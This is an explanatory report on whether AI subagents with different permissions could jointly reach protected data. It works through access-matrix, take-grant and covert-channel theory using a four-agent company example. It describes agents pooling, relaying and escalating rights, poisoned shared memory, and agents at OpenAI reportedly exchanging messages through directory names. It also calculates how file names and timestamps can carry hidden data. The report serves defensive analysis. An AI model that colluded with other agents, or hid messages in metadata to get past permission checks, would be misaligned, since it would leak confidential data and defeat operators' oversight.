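# Whether AI subagents acting together could gain control of shared data that none could reach alone

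## Subagents, shared stores and the question to be answered

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. Developers now often split a large job among several agents. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the job and collects the results, and each subagent does one part. The subagents often use a shared store, meaning any memory, file area, cache or database that more than one of them can access. They may also have different permissions. A permission is the right to perform a specified action, such as reading or writing, on a specified object.

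Giving each agent a narrow set of permissions does not necessarily limit what the agents can reach together. One agent might copy a confidential figure into a shared file, where another agent with no right to the original could read it. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem among human users and ordinary programs for decades. It became a practical problem for AI in 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages and files through a software package store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 such agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

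### How an orchestrator hands out work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such design in detail. A lead agent receives a user's query, plans the work and starts several subagents, typically three to five at once. Each subagent needs a detailed written brief with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether another round is needed. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

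On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 (both since superseded) outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic's engineers attributed most of the advantage to the greater amount of text that several models can process in parallel. These systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat.

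The same account gives two reasons for a shared store. First, a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is limited. The system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saves its plan to memory so that it isn't lost if the context is cut off. Second, details get lost when every result has to pass through the lead agent, and copying long results uses tokens. A subagent can instead write its code or report to an external store and send back a short reference.

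Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a software library for building agents, uses a simpler store. Google's *Multi-Agent Systems in ADK* describes how one agent saves a value under a name in the "session state" and a later agent looks it up. Agents that run in parallel get separate branches of the conversation but read and write the same state. Google advises developers to give each agent's results a distinct name so that agents do not overwrite one another's data, but this does not stop one agent from reading what another has saved.

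A general description of agent memory shows why this is the usual situation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the contents of memory as M, the task as Q, and what agent i currently observes as oᵢ. The agent receives a selection from memory,

mᵢ = R(M, oᵢ, Q),

where R is the retrieval procedure, and then chooses its action from oᵢ, mᵢ and Q. A further procedure adds new material to M, and that material can include the outputs of tools and the agents' own reasoning. R has no term for permissions. Two agents with the same observation and the same task retrieve the same material, whatever each has a right to see. And because tool outputs can enter M, a record that one agent properly read can become a memory that another agent retrieves. A designer can of course build a permission check into R, but it has to be added.

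Shared memory systems often lack controls on who may retrieve what. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces this gap to the systems' origins. Most were designed for one user and one conversation, so their designers worked on finding relevant material. When many agents share a memory system, it must also track who wrote each memory and who may retrieve it. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) proposes moving these decisions from individual applications to a central service that applies one policy to every agent. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving that information than to governing it.

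### What a model sees and what it can reach

Developers often describe subagents as isolated, which can mean that they have separate context windows or separate access. Subagents with separate context windows see different text. Those with separate access can open different files, call different tools or use different credentials (keys, passwords or tokens that prove which permissions their holder has). An agent may be able to open a file that has never appeared in its context window.

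Most products separate contexts by default. In the developer kit for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh conversation. The parent agent sends it a prompt and gets back its final message. This is meant to save context space and keep the agents focused, since a subagent can read dozens of files without filling the parent's context. Tool restrictions are a separate setting. If the developer leaves it blank, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents.

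Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for a hosted service that runs agents, has the clearest example of agents with separate conversations but shared access to data. Each agent has its own conversation history, but all of them "share the same sandbox, filesystem, and vault credentials". (The sandbox is an isolated virtual computer, and the vault stores credentials.) Two subagents in such a session can access the same files even if they have no text in common.

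The service offers some control over access, because each agent's definition lists the outside servers it may use. In one documented set-up, only the definition of a subagent called the researcher lists the code-hosting site GitHub, so the lead agent cannot use GitHub, even though the credential for it belongs to the whole session. However, by default the lead agent may also create subagents as it works, and these inherit its servers and tools. A developer cannot restrict these subagents individually, and has to turn the feature off to allow only agents defined in advance.

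Claude Code mixes the two kinds of separation in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window but starts in the same working directory as the main conversation, and the built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules. Developers can restrict a subagent further, for instance by allowing it only tools that read or by giving it its own copy of the code repository. They can also increase contact between agents by using "agent teams", in which, according to Anthropic, each member keeps its own context window but messages the others directly, without going through the lead.

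Evidence that agents have separate contexts is therefore almost no evidence of what they could obtain as a group. Assessing that requires examining the permissions, credentials and stores.

### The question

To "control" data can mean to read it (obtain its contents), to write it (add, change or delete contents) or to administer it (change who may read or write it). A group of agents might obtain a copy of a payroll table without gaining any power to alter the table, and an agent that can only administer the table may be able to give itself permission to read and write it. The same distinctions apply to metadata, which is data about data, such as file names, timestamps, labels and access lists. For metadata, writing and administering partly overlap, because an access list is itself metadata and whoever can write to it can change who has access to the data it covers.

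Suppose each agent starts with a fixed set of permissions, and let X be some result that those permissions were meant to rule out, such as reading the payroll table. A coalition is a set of agents whose actions together produce a result, whether or not they agreed to it. Write Can(S) for everything that the agents in a set S can bring about together from their starting permissions. The question is then whether there is a coalition S such that

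X is in Can(S), but X is not in Can({a}) for any agent a in S.

The second condition, that no member could have reached the data alone, must hold for every member, including the orchestrator. Many apparent cases fail it. If an orchestrator could have opened a file itself, a subagent that reads the file and reports its contents has given the orchestrator nothing new. If one agent can exploit a software flaw without help, the other agents may have saved it time, but they did not supply the access. The programs that run a shared store count as components too. When a search service has the right to read every record and returns one to an agent that lacks that right, the service could already reach the record alone and failed to check the agent's permissions.

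It also helps to look for a minimal coalition, a group that can produce the result but would fail if it lost any member. If twenty agents were active during a leak and two of them would have been enough to cause it, those two agents' permissions need explaining.

None of this settles whether agents would act on such an opportunity, or whether a different design would remove it. Permissions determine what a group could do, but a group with broad access may have no tendency to use it. Experiments and the record of real systems are needed to learn how its members are disposed to act.

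A coalition can get past its members' individual limits in several ways, and three of them will come up repeatedly.

Pooling is combining data from different agents, each of which is allowed to read its own part. Suppose one subagent can read a staff list with names and employee numbers, and another can read a table of employee numbers and salaries. Together they can work out each person's salary without either agent breaking a rule, although neither source contains that information alone.

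Relaying is when one agent uses its own permission on behalf of another that lacks it. Anthropic's GitHub set-up is an authorised example. The lead agent cannot reach the site, so it asks the researcher to look something up and reads the report. Much useful delegation takes this form, which makes improper relays hard to distinguish from legitimate ones.

Escalation means gaining permissions that nobody assigned. An agent that can edit a folder's access list might add a second agent to it, and the second agent can then open the folder directly. Unlike a relay, this changes the permissions themselves, and the change may outlast the task. Escalation can happen without an attack. Ding and colleagues note that agents keep credentials between tasks, and that a cached credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

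### Collusion, manipulation and accident

Suppose an email from a company's AI assistant contains a confidential salary. The logs show that one agent read the salary and wrote it to a shared file, and that another read the file and sent the email. At least three quite different explanations fit those logs.

The agents may have colluded, meaning that they cooperated toward an end their operators had not authorized. Evidence that they exchanged messages is not enough to establish this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, since the company trains and deploys systems whose agents talk to one another about a common task. Establishing collusion requires knowing what the agents were pursuing and what they were allowed to pursue.

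Alternatively, an outsider may have manipulated the agents. An attacker plants an instruction in a document that one agent will read, that agent saves the instruction to the shared store, and another agent later carries it out. Ding and colleagues describe how such "poisoned" memory can take effect well after the attacker's session is over. The agents may never have had an improper aim of their own.

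The third possibility is an accident. The first agent saved a summary because its job was to save summaries, and the second used it because it was relevant. Ding and colleagues also note that private memories can leak between users or sessions when nothing enforces their scope, which requires no attacker. In a position paper, *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that making each agent behave well individually does not guarantee that the whole system will. Their example is a false statement that one agent produces and others accept and repeat until it becomes hard to detect. The example concerns false rather than confidential information, but if agents readily accept what other agents write, a true and confidential figure should spread just as easily.

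These three causes require different evidence. An experiment in which agents unintentionally leak salaries while doing their work is good evidence that the path exists but weak evidence that agents would conspire. A successful attack by an outsider is also weak evidence of how the same agents behave when nobody is attacking them. But a restriction that closes the path works against all three causes, because it does not depend on anybody's motives.

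### A company assistant

The later arguments use the example of a company that runs an assistant made up of four agents. The company has a payroll table D, a file of shared notes N, an outbox O for messages sent outside the company, and an index I, built from company records so that agents can search them quickly.

| Agent | Job | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Search agent | Query I |
| B | Payroll reader | Read D; write N; grant rights to M |
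| M | Router | Grant rights to C |
| C | Report sender | Read N; write O |

Granting a right here means passing on a right that one holds. B can pass its rights to M, and M can pass to C whatever rights M has at the time.

The company's one rule is that no agent may both read D and write to O. The permissions in the table currently satisfy it, since B can read D but not write to O, C can write to O but not read D, and A and M can do neither. Each permission also has an ordinary justification. B writes to the notes so that other agents can use payroll totals without opening the payroll table, C reads the notes because its reports draw on them, and M grants rights so that an administrator doesn't have to approve every job.

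However, the rule can be read in two ways. The narrow reading concerns permissions, and says that no agent should ever hold both rights, even after other agents have granted it new ones. The broad reading concerns the data, and says that nothing in D should leave through O, whichever agents carry it there. A system could follow the narrow rule and still repeatedly break the broad one. The index I is a further difficulty because it may have been built partly from records that A has no right to open. Whether the four agents can break the rule in either sense depends only on the permissions in the table and what the agents can do with them, so it can be worked out before the system runs.

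## What access-control theory says a coalition can reach

### Why checking each agent misses what a group can do

The usual way to record who may do what in a computer system is an access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. It has a row for each subject, meaning an active party such as a user, a program or an agent, and a column for each thing that subjects can act on. Each cell lists the rights that the subject in that row has over the thing in that column. A subject can have a column as well as a row, because one subject may have rights over another. The company assistant has this matrix:

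| | D (payroll) | N (notes) | O (outbox) | I (index) | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (search agent) | | | | query | | |
| B (payroll reader) | read | write | | | grant | |
| M (router) | | | | | | grant |
| C (report sender) | | read | write | | | |

Every row complies with the company's rule that no agent may both read D and write to O. But the column for N shows that B can write to the notes and C can read them. B can therefore copy a salary from the payroll table into the notes, and C can copy it from there to the outbox. Both agents use only the rights they have, and the route is visible only when their rows are read together.

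Checks on data can fail in the same way as checks on permissions. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives an example in which one agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A filter that checks each contribution for the complete code finds nothing to block.

An obvious repair is to merge a group's rows and check the result. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, give conditions under which this is exactly right. In their model, five agents act on a common set of facts about a system, and what each permission allows depends on those facts, not on who uses it. A coalition can therefore reach precisely what one agent with all of its members' permissions could reach. The danger is that reviewers approve the agents one at a time, while the outcomes depend on their combined permissions.

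For the company, merging rows gives only an upper limit on what the agents can do together. B and C together can read D and write to O, so their merged row breaks the rule. The merged row would still break the rule if the company deleted the notes and every grant right, even though B would then have no way to pass anything to C. Finding out what separate agents can do requires tracing the paths between them, including any they can open by changing permissions.

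### Whether the effect of changing permissions can be predicted

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could always work out which rights might be granted through changes to an access matrix. Their model adds a fixed list of commands to the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a short series of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A command "leaks" a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not have it before. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no series of commands can leak that right.

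Leaks in this sense are often harmless, since any useful system lets people share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting from the matrix, before the test, any subjects the owner trusts not to pass on the right. In the company's matrix, the right to read D is unsafe if B is included, because B can grant it to M. Once B is deleted, the right cannot spread because no remaining subject has it.

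They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The rights a subject has over itself represent the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and they create another subject whenever the machine moves onto unused tape. The matrix leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen, so none can decide safety for every system.

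The construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. If a system has no commands for creating anything, safety becomes decidable, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, a class whose hardest problems probably take exponential time. Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one basic operation. The shortest series of commands leading to a leak then has at most

g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

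steps, where g is the number of kinds of right, |S| is the number of subjects at the start and |O| is the number of objects, with subjects included among the objects. The company has four kinds of right, four subjects and eight objects, which gives a limit of 181 steps. Harrison and colleagues did not consider such systems very realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

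Later work determined more precisely when safety is decidable. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that safety remains undecidable in systems where nothing can be deleted or destroyed, even if each command tests at most two conditions. Safety is decidable in these systems if each command tests only one condition.

An orchestrator that starts new subagents as it works creates new subjects, so the general result is relevant to current agent systems. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, or to find a test that works for a whole class of systems. A designer can make such a test possible by choosing suitable rules for passing on permissions.

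### Taking and granting rights

The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in the 1970s, has such rules. A fast test for safety exists even though subjects can create as many new subjects and objects as they like. The model represents a system as a graph, with a point for each subject or object and arrows labelled with rights. Besides familiar rights such as reading and writing, a subject can have a right to take from something or grant to it. Four rules change the graph:

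- **Take:** if x has a take right over y, and y has some right over z, then x can acquire that right over z.
- **Grant:** if x has a grant right over y and some right over z, then x can give y that right over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any right it has.

Only subjects can apply these rules, and objects such as files are passive.

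If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass in either direction along a take or grant arrow between them. Suppose the arrow only lets B grant rights to M, but B wants a right that M has. B creates a new object, holding take and grant rights over it, and gives M the right to grant to that object. M then grants the wanted right to the object, and B takes the right from the object.

An *island* is a largest group of subjects connected by take or grant arrows in either direction. Every member can acquire any right that another member has. Islands can also exchange rights across a *bridge*, a path whose intermediate points may be passive objects. A bridge is either a chain of take arrows all pointing the same way, or two chains of take arrows, either of which can be empty, that start at opposite ends and meet at a single grant arrow.

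The can-share theorem gives exact conditions for a point x to acquire a right over y. Either x has the right already, or all of the following hold:

1. Some point s has the right over y.
2. Some subject x′ either is x or can pass rights to x by following a chain of take arrows that ends in a grant arrow.
3. Some subject s′ either is s or can take rights from s by following a chain of take arrows.
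4. A series of islands, each joined to the next by a bridge, leads from x′ to s′.

An algorithm can test these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph.

In the company, B, M and C form one island because B can grant to M and M can grant to C. A is an island by itself because a right to query the index does not let anyone pass on rights. B can read D, so M and C can acquire the right to read D.

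In its narrow sense, the rule concerns the permissions themselves. The shortest way to break it is for B to grant M the right to read D and for M to pass that right to C, which then holds both forbidden rights. The minimal coalition is {B, M}. C is not a member, even though the violation appears in its row, because a subject can receive a right without acting. From then on, C can send payroll data out alone, and an investigator who looked only at the later permissions might conclude that no coalition had been involved.

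Bishop also considers theft, in which a subject acquires a right without any of the right's original holders granting it. In one example, Alice locks her vault key in a desk overnight. The head of building security has a master key to the desks and can copy Alice's key. In the model, the master key is a take right. The company has no take rights, so nobody can acquire the right to read D unless B grants it. That would change if an administrator gave M a take right over B, perhaps to let the router recover permissions from an agent that had stopped responding.

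### Moving information without moving rights

A person who shows a colleague a confidential document passes on its contents without changing who may open it. To represent this, Bishop and Snyder added four rules that don't change anyone's permissions.

| Rule | Existing rights | Who must act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x can read y; z can write to y | x and z | Information from z reaches x |
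| Pass | y can read z; y can write to x | y | Information from z reaches x |
| Spy | x can read y; y can read z | x and y | Information from z reaches x |
| Find | z can write to y; y can write to x | y and z | Information from z reaches x |

Post is the most important of these for agents with a shared store. Bishop compares y to a mailbox, where z leaves a letter and x collects it. The two subjects need no rights over each other, and the mailbox doesn't need to act, so it can be any file, cache or database that one agent can write to and another can read.

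The payroll route combines three of the rules. B can post information to C through N. Because B can read D, C can obtain the contents of D through B, which counts as spying even if B cooperates. C can then pass those contents to O. No cell of the access matrix changes at any step. The route complies with the narrow version of the company's rule but violates the broad version, that nothing in D should leave through O.

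The graph shows that information can flow, but not how much. Bishop treats every possible transfer as if it had happened. The permissions do not distinguish a note giving the company's total wage bill from one listing everyone's salary, although the company wants B to write only the first. The analysis is therefore more reliable when it finds no route than when it finds one. A route through N is a reason to examine what B writes there.

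### How many agents have to act

Bishop worked out how many subjects must act to move information from a source to a destination. Each subject has an *access set*, which contains itself and everything it can get rights or information from, or pass them to, through chains of take arrows and its other rights. Bishop's acting graph links two subjects if their access sets overlap, ignoring any shared point that is a third subject that would itself have to act. The fewest subjects that can move the information is the number on the shortest path in this graph from a subject that can obtain it from the source to a subject that can deliver it to the destination.

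For the company, leaving aside A, the access sets are:

- B: {B, D, N, M}
- M: {M, C}
- C: {C, N, O}

The sets for B and C overlap at N, so the two are linked directly. B can read the source and C can write to the destination, so the minimal coalition is {B, C}.

Suppose the company deletes the notes. The sets for B and C no longer overlap, but B's set still overlaps with M's at M, and M's with C's at C. The shortest path is B–M–C, and all three must act. They could pass the right to read D along the chain. Alternatively, they could use the grant rights to replace the notes with a new file. B would create the file, copy payroll data into it, and pass only the right to read that file to M, which would pass that right to C. No agent would ever hold both of the rights that the company wanted to keep apart.

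If the company also removes either grant right, the path breaks and no coalition of these agents can complete the transfer.

| Change to the assistant | Minimal coalition for moving payroll data to O |
|---|---|
| None | {B, C} |
| Remove both grant rights, keep N | {B, C} |
| Remove N | {B, M, C} |
| Remove N and B's right to grant to M | None |
| Remove N and M's right to grant to C | None |

Every coalition includes B because the system has no take rights, so nobody can obtain payroll data unless B acts. B can help without knowing it, because the mailbox route only requires B to write an ordinary note.

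Bishop found that stealing information never takes more conspirators than stealing the right to read it, and sometimes takes fewer. A review that checks only for unauthorized changes to permissions can therefore miss the smallest coalition able to steal the information. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) also used the number of conspirators needed to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft of information across a network.

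Bishop proved that subjects are completely isolated if and only if no bridge or path for information connects any two of them, and added that such a system would be useless because its processes could not communicate. A subject that creates another must also immediately give up its rights to take from, grant to, read and write to the new subject, or the two remain connected. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' results cannot meet that standard, so a practical design has to block access to particular data and leave other paths open.

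### Rules that require several agents

Organizations have long used *separation of duty*, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, quotes Roger Needham's 1973 explanation of why a lock with two keys is better than a lock with one: "No single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it.

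They state such a policy as a set of permissions {p₁, …, pₙ} and a number k. Any group of users who together have all the permissions must include at least k people. Their example is buying goods, which requires permissions to place an order, record the invoice, confirm delivery and authorize payment. One policy requires at least three people for the four permissions, and another requires at least two for ordering and paying. Suppose Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payment, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, so the two-person policy holds. But together they have all four permissions, which breaks the three-person policy.

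Li and colleagues proved that checking these policies is coNP-complete in general, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst cases. Their proof translates the set covering problem, which asks whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. Here the items are permissions, and each user has a set of them. The straightforward algorithm takes time that grows exponentially only with k, so small values are manageable. When k = 2, checking each user alone is enough.

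The narrow form of the company's rule is a policy with k = 2 that covers the rights to read D and write to O. It sets a minimum size for a coalition but does not prevent one, and {B, C} meets that minimum exactly. Sahoo and Shenk similarly conclude that requiring one AI agent to approve what another has set up raises the number of agents needed for a violation, but does not by itself make the system safe against coalitions.

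Changing permissions over time can also defeat the lower limit. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to place orders, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can then pay for the earlier order without ever holding both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest cancelling unfinished tasks when a permission changes, or recording who did each step. The same care is necessary with an agent whose permissions change between tasks while its files or memories persist.

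Brewer and Nash's 1989 model represents the "Chinese wall" rules against conflicts of interest, which stop a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential data from seeing a competitor's. The model sorts data into sets, one for each client, and groups the sets of competing clients into a conflict class. Each subject may read at most one set in each class. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) restates the original theorems more precisely and checks them with automated proof tools. One of these theorems is that a conflict class containing n sets needs at least n subjects for every set to have a reader. A firm with four competing banks as clients therefore needs at least four agents to cover them all.

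The limit on reading does not stop those agents from helping one another. Capozucca and colleagues describe a case in which two subjects both obey the limit. The first has read one bank's data and may also read a file in an unrelated class. The second reads a competing bank's data and copies it into that file, where the first can read it.

Brewer and Nash prevent this with a separate rule about writing. A subject may write to a set only if all the confidential data it has read comes from that set. Data cleared for general release is exempt. The rule keeps confidential data in its own set. At the company, it would stop B from writing to N after reading D, unless N counted as part of the payroll data. If N did count, C could not read N and then write to O. The protection comes from restricting what subjects write after reading, not from the minimum number of subjects. The rule would also stop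 the report sender from using the payroll totals in the notes, unless somebody had cleared those totals for release.

### Blocking every minimal coalition

Once a designer has a list of minimal coalitions, they can block every one by removing at least one element from each. A set that contains at least one element from every coalition is called a *hitting set*. The designer usually wants the smallest hitting set, or the one whose removal least disrupts useful work.

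Sahoo and Shenk used this method on five agents that operate computing infrastructure. The aim was to prevent the agents from restarting a workload that the authorities had lawfully stopped. No agent could restart it alone from the starting conditions, but 10 of the 31 possible coalitions could. Each of the ten contained at least one of two minimal coalitions, a pair and a group of three, which had one agent in common. Removing a single permission from that agent blocked every route. However, a removal that works at the start may fail later, because earlier actions can leave behind facts that reduce the number of further permissions a violation requires. In their example, only removals that included the permission to restart workloads worked from every starting point they considered. They worked everything out by hand for one invented system, so the proportion of dangerous coalitions is not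 an estimate for real systems.

The company's case shows why the list should record permissions as well as agents. Counting agents gives only one minimal coalition, {B, C}, because {B, M, C} contains it and so is not minimal. Counting permissions reveals two separate routes:

- Through the notes: B reads D, B writes N, C reads N, C writes O.
- Through grants: B reads D, B grants to M, M grants to C, C writes O.

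Removing B's right to read D or C's right to write to O blocks both routes, but the agent that loses the right cannot do its job. To keep both rights and still block both routes, the company must remove one of the two rights over N and one of the two grant rights. An administrator who had listed only {B, C} might remove C's right to read N and overlook the grants.

Finding the smallest hitting set is hard for long lists of coalitions because it is equivalent to the set-covering problem. Finding every minimal coalition, which has to be done first, may be even harder. Both steps are manageable for four agents with seven permissions but could be difficult for a system that starts hundreds of subagents.

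Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, looked for minimal coalitions in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They defined 599 possible outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the working folder. For 13 configurations of the three products, they worked out which combinations of agents, reviewing models and human users could bring about each outcome.

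In Codex's two modes that require approvals, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those required both the agent and a reviewer. The "Full Access" mode only raised the number of possible outcomes to 599, but it let the agent bring about every one alone. In Gemini CLI's least restrictive mode, adding a reviewing model increased the average number of participants required from 1.013 to 1.993, while the same 552 outcomes remained possible.

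Subagents could usually do alone what the main agent could already do. Chen and colleagues call this replication, as opposed to separation, in which the added participant is necessary. Eligible subagents that Codex started had the same permissions as the main agent. In OpenCode, even a subagent meant for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes available to the system. Some Gemini CLI subagents had narrower powers, and one could bring about none of the outcomes.

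These results suggest that in many current products a single subagent can already read the protected file, so the agents do not need to combine their permissions. The outcomes in this study that did need two participants required a user or a reviewing model, rather than two ordinary subagents with complementary access. Systems like the company's, which deliberately give their subagents different permissions, are the ones where a coalition of subagents could reach data that none could reach alone.

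### What the calculations leave out

The calculations assume that every member of a coalition will use its permissions however the route requires, except in cases of theft, where the owner's help isn't needed. They show what a coalition of AI agents could do, but not whether the agents would do it.

A coalition can also have fewer independent members than it has agents. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, count components under common control as a single "trust domain". If one program can rewrite another's rules, supply all the inputs it accepts or turn it off, the second program provides no independent check. In their analysis of a protocol from their own company, the ordinary route required five domains, but a route that replaced certificates required only three. An analyst who considered only the ordinary route would have overestimated the size of the coalition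 needed.

The same error arises whenever the analyst misses a route. As Chen and colleagues point out, an extra route can only add to the groups that can reach the data, so a measured minimum of two participants may really be one. A finding that no coalition can succeed is equally provisional, because it covers only the channels in the graph. The company's graph, for example, leaves out the program that builds index I, and that program has to read records to index them.

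## How metadata and search indexes leak across permission boundaries

Suppose the company deletes the shared notes N and removes B's right to grant permissions to M. The graph then shows no route by which a coalition could move payroll data to the outbox. But suppose B and C also share a log folder, where B may create files and C may see file names but not open the files. B can put a salary in a file name, and C can read it in the folder listing. The graph doesn't include this route because it has no point for the listing.

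A covert channel is a path for information through a feature that was not meant for communication. File names, timestamps, error messages and response times can all serve as covert channels.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without that data reaching the program's owner. Denying the program access to other files doesn't solve this, because it needs the confidential data to do its job. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

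In Lampson's more obvious examples, the program could store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to the owner's directory, or send a message. It could also put the data in a temporary file and let the owner read it before the program finishes and the file is destroyed. Less obviously, it could encode data in its bill, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the slowdown.

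A program can leak data even if it only has permission to read files. Many systems stop one program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading. The leaking program can therefore open a file for reading to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and the owner's program can detect the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. Two more files act as clocks that keep the programs in step. The leaking program can send any amount of data this way without changing the contents of a file.

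Lampson used "covert channel" only for paths like the slowdown, but later authors extended the term to stored data. They usually distinguish *storage channels*, which change something another program can inspect, from *timing channels*, which change how long something takes. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives filling up a disk as an example of a storage channel and using up processor time as an example of a timing channel. It adds that one kind can often be converted into the other.

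Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, which is impractical. A weaker rule lets it call programs that the customer trusts, and requires every other program it calls to be confined too. For AI agents, this means that a confined subagent may start only confined subagents. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, a condition that agents with lasting memory don't meet.

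### How much a name can carry

A file name can hold a surprising amount. If names use an alphabet of 64 symbols, each symbol carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A name of 200 characters and a credential of 30 characters in the same alphabet therefore hold

200 × 6 = 1,200 bits and 30 × 6 = 180 bits.

One name can hold six such credentials. A salary of up to about a million pounds takes 20 bits, so B could send C the salaries of 500 employees in nine names, provided both have the employees in the same order. An agent that can create names can therefore send messages to anyone who can list them. Agents at OpenAI used directory names this way.

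Restricting which file names B can use reduces how much data it can send but doesn't stop it from sending any. If an administrator approves only 180 names, B can still send the credential by using each name as one bit, creating the file for a 1 and leaving it out for a 0. If B can set timestamps, it can encode about 10.5 bits per file by choosing one of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so 18 files would be enough.

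Designers who cannot close a channel can try to slow it down. *Multilevel Security* reports that the lowest rate developers have consistently achieved in ordinary shared operating systems is about one bit per second. At that rate, a five-megabyte satellite photograph would take more than a year to leak but a 180-bit credential would take three minutes, so a slow channel is tolerable for large secrets but still dangerous for keys.

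Metadata can also reveal a secret that nobody is trying to send. *Multilevel Security* describes a woman whose visit to a sexual health clinic was revealed because her insurer did not remind her about a smear test. Her regular doctor knew the test was due, but the insurer sent no reminder because it knew the clinic had already done it.

Suppose a user with low clearance tries to create a file called "agents" in a file system where a secret file already has that name. Refusing reveals that the secret file exists, while accepting leaves the system with two files of the same name. Military databases have handled this in two ways. In the American approach, a user who assigns a secret cargo to a ship also enters a cover story for users with low clearance to see. In the British approach, those users see the word "classified", which prevents them from assigning the ship another cargo but reveals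 that something is hidden. An agent system makes the same choice when it answers a forbidden request with "not found" or "permission denied".

### Noninterference and why it can fail when systems are connected

Listing channels one at a time leaves the designer wondering what the list has missed. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a test that does not depend on a list. Call confidential inputs and outputs "high" and public ones "low". A system satisfies *noninterference* if, for every possible sequence of inputs w,

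low outputs(w) = low outputs(w with all high inputs removed).

Somebody who sees only the low outputs then learns nothing about the high inputs, whatever feature might have carried the information. But the test depends on a complete description of the outputs. If the description leaves out response times, a system can pass and still have a timing channel.

The company's assistant fails this test by design. If payroll entries are high inputs and external reports are low outputs, a report that includes the total wage bill will change whenever a salary does. If one person's arrival is the only change between two successive totals, comparing them can reveal that person's salary. Most useful systems need exceptions like this, and somebody has to decide what each one may reveal.

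Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers only deterministic systems, whose inputs determine their outputs. For other systems, a related property called *deducibility security* requires everything a low observer sees to be consistent with every possible sequence of high inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens to such properties when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996), a later report by Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, gives an example with two systems.

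The first system sends and receives some number of high messages. It then sends the low message "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on the total number of high messages it has sent and received. Somebody who sees "odd" learns nothing about the messages it received, because the system may have sent any number of its own, so the system is secure alone. The second system works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it, and it is also secure alone.

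When the two systems are connected, each one's high messages go to the other, and the first one's "stop" goes to the second. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and nothing arrives from outside, both report "odd". If the first system also receives one high message from outside, its count is four, so it reports "even" while the second still reports "odd". The words differ exactly when the number of outside messages is odd, so anyone who sees differing words can tell that a high message came in. Each system's own messages had made its count uninformative, but comparing the two counts cancels those messages out.

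That example leaks only one bit, but a connection can also expose everything. *Multilevel Security* describes a device with two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, and a random key R. The device publishes

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R,

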